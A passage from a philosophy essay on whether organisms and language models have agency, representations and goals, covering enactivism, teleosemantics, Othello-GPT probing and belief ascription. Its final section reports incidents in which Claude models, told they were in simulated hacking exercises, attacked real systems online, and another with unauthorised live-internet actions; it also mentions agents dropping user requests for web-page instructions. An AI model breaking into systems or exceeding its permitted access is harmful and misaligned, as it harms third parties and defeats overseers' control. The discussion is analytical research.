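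Pollon objects that it is unclear what "central" means. The most straightforward biological readings fail to separate action from other behaviour. If it means the central nervous system, for instance, it excludes paramecia, which have none. If we adjust the meaning to fit Burge's examples, we end up requiring mental representations after all. Pollon concludes that no biological finding could refute the account. Burge did call it a guide rather than a definition, but it is too loose to tell us much about machines.

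Burge's description might suit some robots better than it suits an amoeba. A walking robot with one controller for all its limbs has an obvious centre, and its walking involves the whole machine. Only the word "organism" excludes it, and Burge's wider view of the mind supports that restriction less than one might expect. According to Sims's *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Burge distinguishes what makes a perception accurate from what helps the perceiver survive. A machine that has no need to keep itself alive could then still perceive things accurately or inaccurately. Sims disagrees, and ties the simplest intentionality to the future conditions that an organism must seek or avoid to preserve its organisation.

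Pollon proposes instead that basic agency is the ability to move towards the best overall place, given several needs that may conflict. The water flea *Daphnia* does this when it moves up and down in a lake each day, using several senses to balance its needs. A robot that weighed its battery level against the risk of overheating would do something similar, although Pollon has biological needs in mind.

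### Do the conditions describe agents or define them?

The enactive conditions fit bacteria and people well, but that may be because philosophers found them by looking at organisms. Barandiaran and colleagues say that they argued from common usage and that they find it very difficult to imagine something that meets all three conditions but is not an agent. This difficulty is a reason to think the conditions are sufficient, but it does not show that every agent must meet them.

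Their test cases are a gas, a cell, a person with tremors, a kitten and a bacterium. The tremor case suggests that action needs some norm. But none of the cases is a machine that flexibly pursues an assigned goal, so they do not test whether the norm has to come from self-maintenance.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a more general argument about individuality. If a clock counts as one thing only because an observer treats it as one, something must make the observer one thing too. That cannot always be another observer, so at least one thing must mark itself off as an individual. This argument is convincing, but it does not show that every agent marks itself off in this way.

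Other accounts of agency do not start from life. *Why people are atypical agents* proposes taking simple feedback-governed systems such as insects as the standard examples, and counting people as agents only by extension, as we do with countries and corporations. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, note that people often see agency as a property of living systems, but base their own account on control within hierarchies. Davoody Beni's 2026 proposal makes the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions the only essential property of agents, so self-maintenance is not part of the definition. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential property of some systems or something we only ascribe to them.

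### Goals that do not help their owners

Some organisms pursue goals that do them no good. Barandiaran and Rama describe a bird migrating to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. They say the place still guides its flight, as a demolished concert hall might still inspire a musician who had dreamed of playing there. But on the 2009 definition, an agent must regulate its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help maintain the agent. Read strictly, this would mean the bird's flight is not an action.

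A defender could say that migrating usually helps such birds, but that explains the flight by what happened on other occasions, and the theory was supposed to rely on how the bird is organised now. The defender could instead say that the flight maintains the bird's habit of migrating, but any habit, including a compulsion, maintains itself in this sense, so the condition would exclude very little.

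Pacific salmon are a harder case, because they normally die after swimming upriver to spawn. A selected-effects theory can explain why spawning counts as success, since selection favoured the ancestors that spawned, but the journey does not keep the salmon alive. If the salmon is still pursuing a goal of its own, then a goal need not help to maintain whatever pursues it. In that case, the fact that a chess program gains nothing by winning does not by itself show that winning isn't its goal.

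## Do language models represent the world and pursue goals?

A language model gains no more by succeeding than a chess program does, so any beliefs or goals it has are more likely to come from its training than from a need to maintain itself. That training has two main stages, and success means something different in each.

In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training method then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions, the network can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant.

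In the second stage, post-training, engineers usually start by training the network to imitate good responses to example instructions. Then people compare pairs of responses, and the training method makes the network more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Engineers can also reward results that a computer can check, such as a program passing its tests.

### What does predicting text select for?

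In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model trained only on text can have internal states that are about dogs or rainstorms and not just about words. Drawing on teleosemantics, they require that the state carry information about something in the world, and that evolution, learning or training have selected it because it carries that information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write about rain partly because it rains, so text carries information about the weather. This link is indirect, but most people know about enriched uranium only from other people, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

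The second condition is harder, because pre-training rewards a network for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 60% of the texts that name Australia's capital give Canberra, which is correct, and 40% give Sydney. For each text, the training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. A network that gives Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.67, using natural logarithms. One that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average penalty of 1.85. Pre-training therefore favours the network that reproduces the mistake as often as it appears in the texts.

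*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly says that models learn patterns in "human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself".

The Canberra example shows what text pre-training rewards, but a network may still need to keep track of the world to write that text. Suppose that in a story Ann puts her key in a tin, carries the tin to the kitchen and goes out to the garden. If the story continues "Later she needs the key, so she goes back to the", a network that keeps track of the key will predict "kitchen". There are vastly more ways to tell such a story than there are places for the key to be, so tracking the key takes far fewer parameters than memorising stories.

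Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish the network's immediate function, which is to predict the next token, from other functions it may perform by predicting it. They argue that pre-training can select for states that track the world, at least in limited domains, though they are more tentative about this than about the same claim for post-training.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also published in 2026, agree that training is the kind of process that teleosemantics requires. Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts the parameters specifically to reduce error. They do not think this difference matters, because both processes set a standard for success and failure. This is a good reason to say that training selects, but it doesn't settle what training selects for. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representing the world helps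 a model predict text about it.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod doubts that learning to predict text gives a network functions that involve the world. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no word refers to anything, and argues that a network could learn to predict texts in this language just as well. But these texts would carry no information about keys or kitchens, so there would be nothing for the network to track. The example shows that a network can predict well without representing the world, but it leaves open whether a network represents the world when doing so helps it to predict.

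### A board the network never saw

The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 experiment with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to give legal moves a high probability. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes had an error rate of only 1.7%.

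This result does not show that the network itself uses a board, because its activity might simply store the list of moves, and the probes might have learned enough about Othello to work out the position from that list. The researchers therefore altered the activity so that, for example, a black square would register as white. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. Memorising past games does not explain the network's success either, because a network trained on games with only three of Othello's four possible opening moves did equally well on games with the fourth.

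What the experiment shows depends on the theory of representation:

- If carrying information is enough for representation, the accuracy of the probes is already strong evidence.
- Fodor also required a representation to have effects on behaviour, and the altered boards show that this activity does.
- Dretske, Papineau and Shea also look at how the activity came to have these effects. Training built connections that use the activity because it matched the position, so it represents the position. When the researchers alter it, it misrepresents the position, and the network suggests moves that are illegal in the real game.
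- Neander's rule, that a state means what the system has the function of responding to, gives a different result, as it did for the frog. The network has only ever responded to lists of moves, so the activity might mean only that moves of a certain kind have occurred.

Neander's answer is more plausible here than it was for the frog. A fly exists whether or not a frog sees it, but a computer can produce lists of legal Othello moves without any discs or board, so the position is little more than a summary of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello work like a grammar, which allows some moves and forbids others. They also report later evidence that the network gets from position to move using thousands of separate rules rather than a few general ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that predicting text can produce an internal model of something the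 text never displays, but weaker evidence that the model is of the world outside the text.

### Do the patterns match colours or colour words?

Other early experiments looked for patterns that match the physical world. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared the activity that colour words produce in language models with a standard map of how people see colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity, and the match was modest but statistically significant. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from models' activity.

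Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why such a match is not enough. Two structures correspond if the relations between the parts of one mirror the relations between the parts of the other. This condition is so easy to meet that almost anything corresponds to something. The match must also help explain how the system succeeds at some task. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal, and the rat succeeds because the pattern matches the layout of the places.

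It is harder to say that a model represents the world if its only task is to continue text. People use "violet" and "purple" in similar sentences, so activity in the model that matches the similarities between colours will also match similarities in how people use the words. If the match with word use explains the model's success more directly, on this theory the activity represents word use. Williams takes seriously the possibility that text-only models represent the world, but thinks researchers can establish this only by finding out which match the models exploit.

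More recent findings are harder to explain purely by how people use particular words. Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The same core features become active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the network put the result into the right language. Such a feature does not simply represent which words appear near a particular English word. A defender of the statistical view could reply that words with the same meaning have similar patterns of use in every language. But those patterns are so abstract, and so closely tied to what the words refer to, that it is unclear what denying reference adds.

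It is also unclear whether such contents would match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward without dividing it up as people do. A pattern that researchers label "purple" might then stand for something that no human language has a word for.

### Truth, or what the raters believe?

Post-training can correct the Canberra mistake. If raters prefer the answer "Canberra", training strengthens whatever internal states help the model produce it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as their most straightforward case. When raters reward accuracy, success depends on the facts about Australia, not on what most texts say. The model can still often be wrong, because a state can have the function of tracking a fact and fail to track it.

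*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* explains the same change differently, arguing that fine-tuning, the adjustment of a pre-trained model, redirects the model's representations towards human beliefs. Raters can reward only what they think is true, so if they all believed that Australia's capital was Sydney, training would strengthen the answer "Sydney". By contrast, a pellet would not feed the frog, whatever anyone believed. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, also accepts that what matters is a link between representations and things in the world, but thinks that how language models get one is still an unsolved problem.

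A state shaped by human feedback can still be about the world rather than about human beliefs. A child who learns from a teacher that Canberra is the capital of Australia has a belief about Australia, not about the teacher, even though a mistaken teacher would have rewarded a different answer. If raters look up the facts, the facts explain which answers the raters reward, and the raters' beliefs only transmit the facts' influence. But if raters share a mistake, training rewards answers that repeat it. In that case, the ICML paper's description fits better on a theory such as Shea's, which bases content on whatever most directly explains success.

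Checkable results weaken the objection further. When a model writes a program, engineers choose the tests, but their beliefs do not determine whether the program passes. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention recent robots trained on images, language and records of movement. Some of these robots' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain result in the physical world.

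Grindrod also objects to relying on post-training because pre-training is what makes language models impressive. He argues that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether a model has intentional states. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions. A frog cannot write an essay, for example, but its brain states may be about flies.

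This is a fair reply, but their view has an awkward consequence. They imagine two networks with the same parameters. One reached them through pre-training and preference training, and the other, by coincidence, through pre-training alone. The two would answer every question the same way, but any state that owes its content to preference training in the first network would lack that content in the second. Anyone who finds this verdict hard to accept about Swampman will find it no easier here.

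*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that any of this training could produce underived meaning, because the significance of a model's picture of the world "depends entirely on human interpretation and uptake". The words on the screen do depend on interpretation for their meaning, as a road sign does, but the claim fits the activity inside Othello-GPT less well. The first researchers looked for black and white discs, but a later group found that the network's activity can be described more simply by treating each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. If the meaning of the activity depended only on interpretation, the later group would have had nothing to discover.

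### Can the words mean something if the model does not?

Grindrod argues that models' words are about things, and his argument does not require models to have mental content. He draws partly on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who divided the users of a name into producers and consumers. People who knew Aristotle were producers, because they could add to what others said about him. Everyone alive today is a consumer, who can use the name only because the practice of using it already exists. Grindrod suggests that a language model can be a consumer too.

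Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take the opposite view, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Evans also thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a naming practice, so Grindrod has to drop that part of Evans's theory. He can reply that although people needed intentions to set up the conventions of English, following a convention may require less.

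The kind of meaning that Grindrod defends depends on a community of speakers, so it doesn't show what states the model itself has. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. Whether the sentences mean anything when this person says them is a separate question from whether the person has beliefs.

### From predicting words to finishing tasks

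Butlin's reason for denying that AlexNet is an agent also applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. The text used in pre-training is already written, so the model's predictions cannot change it. Pre-training therefore never teaches the model to make text easier to predict, for example by repeating the word "ha", although a model that could steer the text would score better that way. The forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly observes that existing pure predictors never visibly act to make their own predictions come true.

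One finding seems to count against this. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry, features for the rhyming word become active before it starts the line that will end with that word. The model looks like it is choosing words to set up a later rhyme. But planning ahead would also help a pure predictor. Human poets choose the middle of a line to suit its end, so working out where the poet is heading helps to predict the next word. The planning could therefore come from learning how poets pursue rhymes, without the model learning to pursue anything itself. On a theory that defines action by the reasoning behind it, this might still be enough for action, as it might be for the network that copied a Sokoban player's plans.

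Rewarding whole responses changes what a model can learn. Suppose a model writes a 200-word reply and then receives a single score. Whether it can meet Butlin's conditions for agency seems to depend on what counts as an output, and no fact about the model determines that. If each word counts as an output, an early word becomes part of the input for later ones, and training gives the early word some of the credit for the final score. The model then seems able to meet the conditions. But if the whole reply counts as one output, the reply has no effect on which question comes next. Training is then a bandit problem, like choosing between slot machines, and Butlin denies that learning to solve such problems makes a system an agent.

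Tasks with many steps remove this ambiguity. A model repairing a program might open a file, run the tests, read the error message, change a line and run the tests again. Opening the file brings no reward in itself, but it helps the model find the fault, and the file's contents do not depend on the model. However we divide up the outputs, earlier ones affect later inputs, and the reward comes at the end.

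A model that has learned from rewards on such tasks therefore seems to meet both of Butlin's conditions. Its outputs depend on its inputs partly because of learning, and the learning is sensitive to how one step leads to another. The case is weaker for a model that learned the same steps only by imitating records of people repairing programs, because it resembles the network that imitated DQN. Many current models have learned in both ways. Since Butlin allows agency to develop gradually, whether they are agents should also be a matter of degree.

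A language model can adapt within a task even though companies normally keep its parameters fixed while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models can improve after seeing a few examples in a conversation. A coding agent whose first repair fails the tests can use the error message to try a different one. A model that adapts in this way fits Butlin's later criterion, that a system itself changes in response to information about its goals, better than a frozen DQN does. The adaptation usually disappears when the session ends, but people also forget many things they learn for a single task.

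### Do they want anything?

A coding agent could meet Butlin's conditions for minimal agency without having anything like human beliefs and desires. List argues that we have good reasons to ascribe beliefs and desires to many AI systems too. He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. If we can explain a system well only by taking the intentional stance, he regards this as evidence that it is an agent, not as what makes it one. Physicists reason similarly when they accept that gravity exists because theories that include it explain so much.

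List adds that even when a description of a system in terms of its algorithm is correct, a description in terms of beliefs can also be true. A cell-by-cell description of a voter's brain does not explain why the person voted for one party rather than another. McCarthy had made a similar point about finding faults in programs.

Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents provide striking evidence for this view. These agents divide a large task into smaller ones, often write out a plan and follow it, and try again when something fails. It is natural to say that the agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's requirements and an intention to carry out its plan.

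Sceptics can reply that a system has beliefs only if it behaves consistently enough for beliefs to explain what it does, but a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. If a man who had no wish to mislead anyone directed polite strangers to the left for the station and rude ones to the right, we would doubt that he had any belief about where the station was. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires.

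List answers the related objection that models merely produce statistically suitable text by suggesting that accurate beliefs might help them produce it. Whether models have beliefs is then, as he says, largely an empirical matter. But a state that represents the station correctly may not control the model's answers reliably enough to be a belief about it.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two other replies. The first is that each conversation produces a different agent, so the agent playing chess in one conversation wants to win and has no interest in the poem that the agent in another is writing. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, some of which are lies. The second reply is risky without independent evidence of what the model believes, because it could treat any inconsistency as evidence of a hidden belief. The first is more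 promising, because a coding agent can pursue one aim over many steps even if the same model would do something different in another conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein also give three reasons to doubt that the goals of current agents are really theirs. The user supplies the goal, the agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and there may be no clear order of priority among the influences on its behaviour, which include pre-training, post-training, the company's standing instructions and the user's request.

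The first of these reasons is the weakest, because a builder can adopt a customer's plan for a house and then want to finish it. The second no longer applies to every system. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that many now have external memory and other tools, and ask whether the content then belongs to the model, the whole system or a process that extends over time. The patchwork is the most serious, because a system may fail Shea's requirement that an agent's purposes fit together even when it does each separate task well. For example, an agent that drops a user's request as soon as it reads a different instruction on a web page is hard to describe as wanting to do either.

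### Did a false belief explain a break-in?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the aim is to break into a practice system and find a hidden item. The company had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. According to TechSpot, a review of 141,006 test runs had found three such incidents by July, across six runs.

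A natural explanation is that the models attacked real systems because they falsely believed the systems were simulated. This is literally true only if a model had a state that represented its surroundings as simulated, and that state made a difference to what it did. List's account of control provides a test for the second condition, which is that the model would not have attacked without the state and, with it, would also have attacked in other similar circumstances.

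The reported facts do not settle whether the models pass this test. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A stubborn false belief would explain this, but so would a lack of concern about whether the target was real. However, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, drawing on the company's July statement, reports that in at least one run a model recognised that its target was real and stopped without being prompted. In that run, the difference between real and simulated seems to have affected what the model did. Anthropic warned in the same statement that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

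Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken statement that it was offline cannot explain what it did.

Dennett would count the belief as literal if ascribing it let us predict the models' behaviour well across many situations. If "it thought the target was simulated" and "it did not care" predicted the same behaviour in every possible test, he would say there was no further fact about which was right. But their predictions differ, because a model with the false belief should stop once it has convincing evidence that the target is real, while an indifferent model should carry on.

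Coelho Mollo and Millière's first question is whether training selected any state for carrying information about whether a situation is real. If a model had trained only in simulations, and its score never depended on noticing this, that training would not have given any state the function of distinguishing real targets from simulated ones. The model could still have learned from text what "simulation" means and combined that with its instructions. The resulting state would then be false because the instructions were false, just as a person's belief can be false because it came from a mistaken guide.

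The ICML paper's view has a stranger result. The testers thought that the models were offline. If post-training directs a model's states towards human beliefs, a state that matched the testers' belief was correct by that standard, even though the testers were wrong about the connection. This makes it hard to explain what went wrong in terms of the model's own error, which is a reason to prefer a theory on which the state was about the connection, at least if the state guided what the model did with it.

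The break-ins could be actions on Butlin's theory even if no belief caused them, provided that the models had learned from reward to take steps that lead to later success. Enactivists such as Barandiaran would deny that they were actions, because nothing in the exercise mattered to the models' own survival or to a network of habits that they had to maintain. Searle would deny that the models had beliefs, so he would attribute the false belief that explains the break-ins to the people who set up the test.

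Researchers could better test whether the false belief is literal by combining the methods used on Othello-GPT with changes to the instructions. In safe, isolated tests, they could tell a model sometimes that its target is real and sometimes that it is simulated, and train a probe to tell the two cases apart from the model's internal activity. They could then alter that activity while keeping the instructions the same. If the model stopped attacking when they set the activity to "real", and attacked when they set it to "simulated", the state would be making the difference that List's test requires. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and employees for its own investigation. Transcripts can show what a model did and wrote, but they are a poor substitute for this experiment, because a model that believed its target was simulated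 and one that did not care whether it was real could have left the same record.
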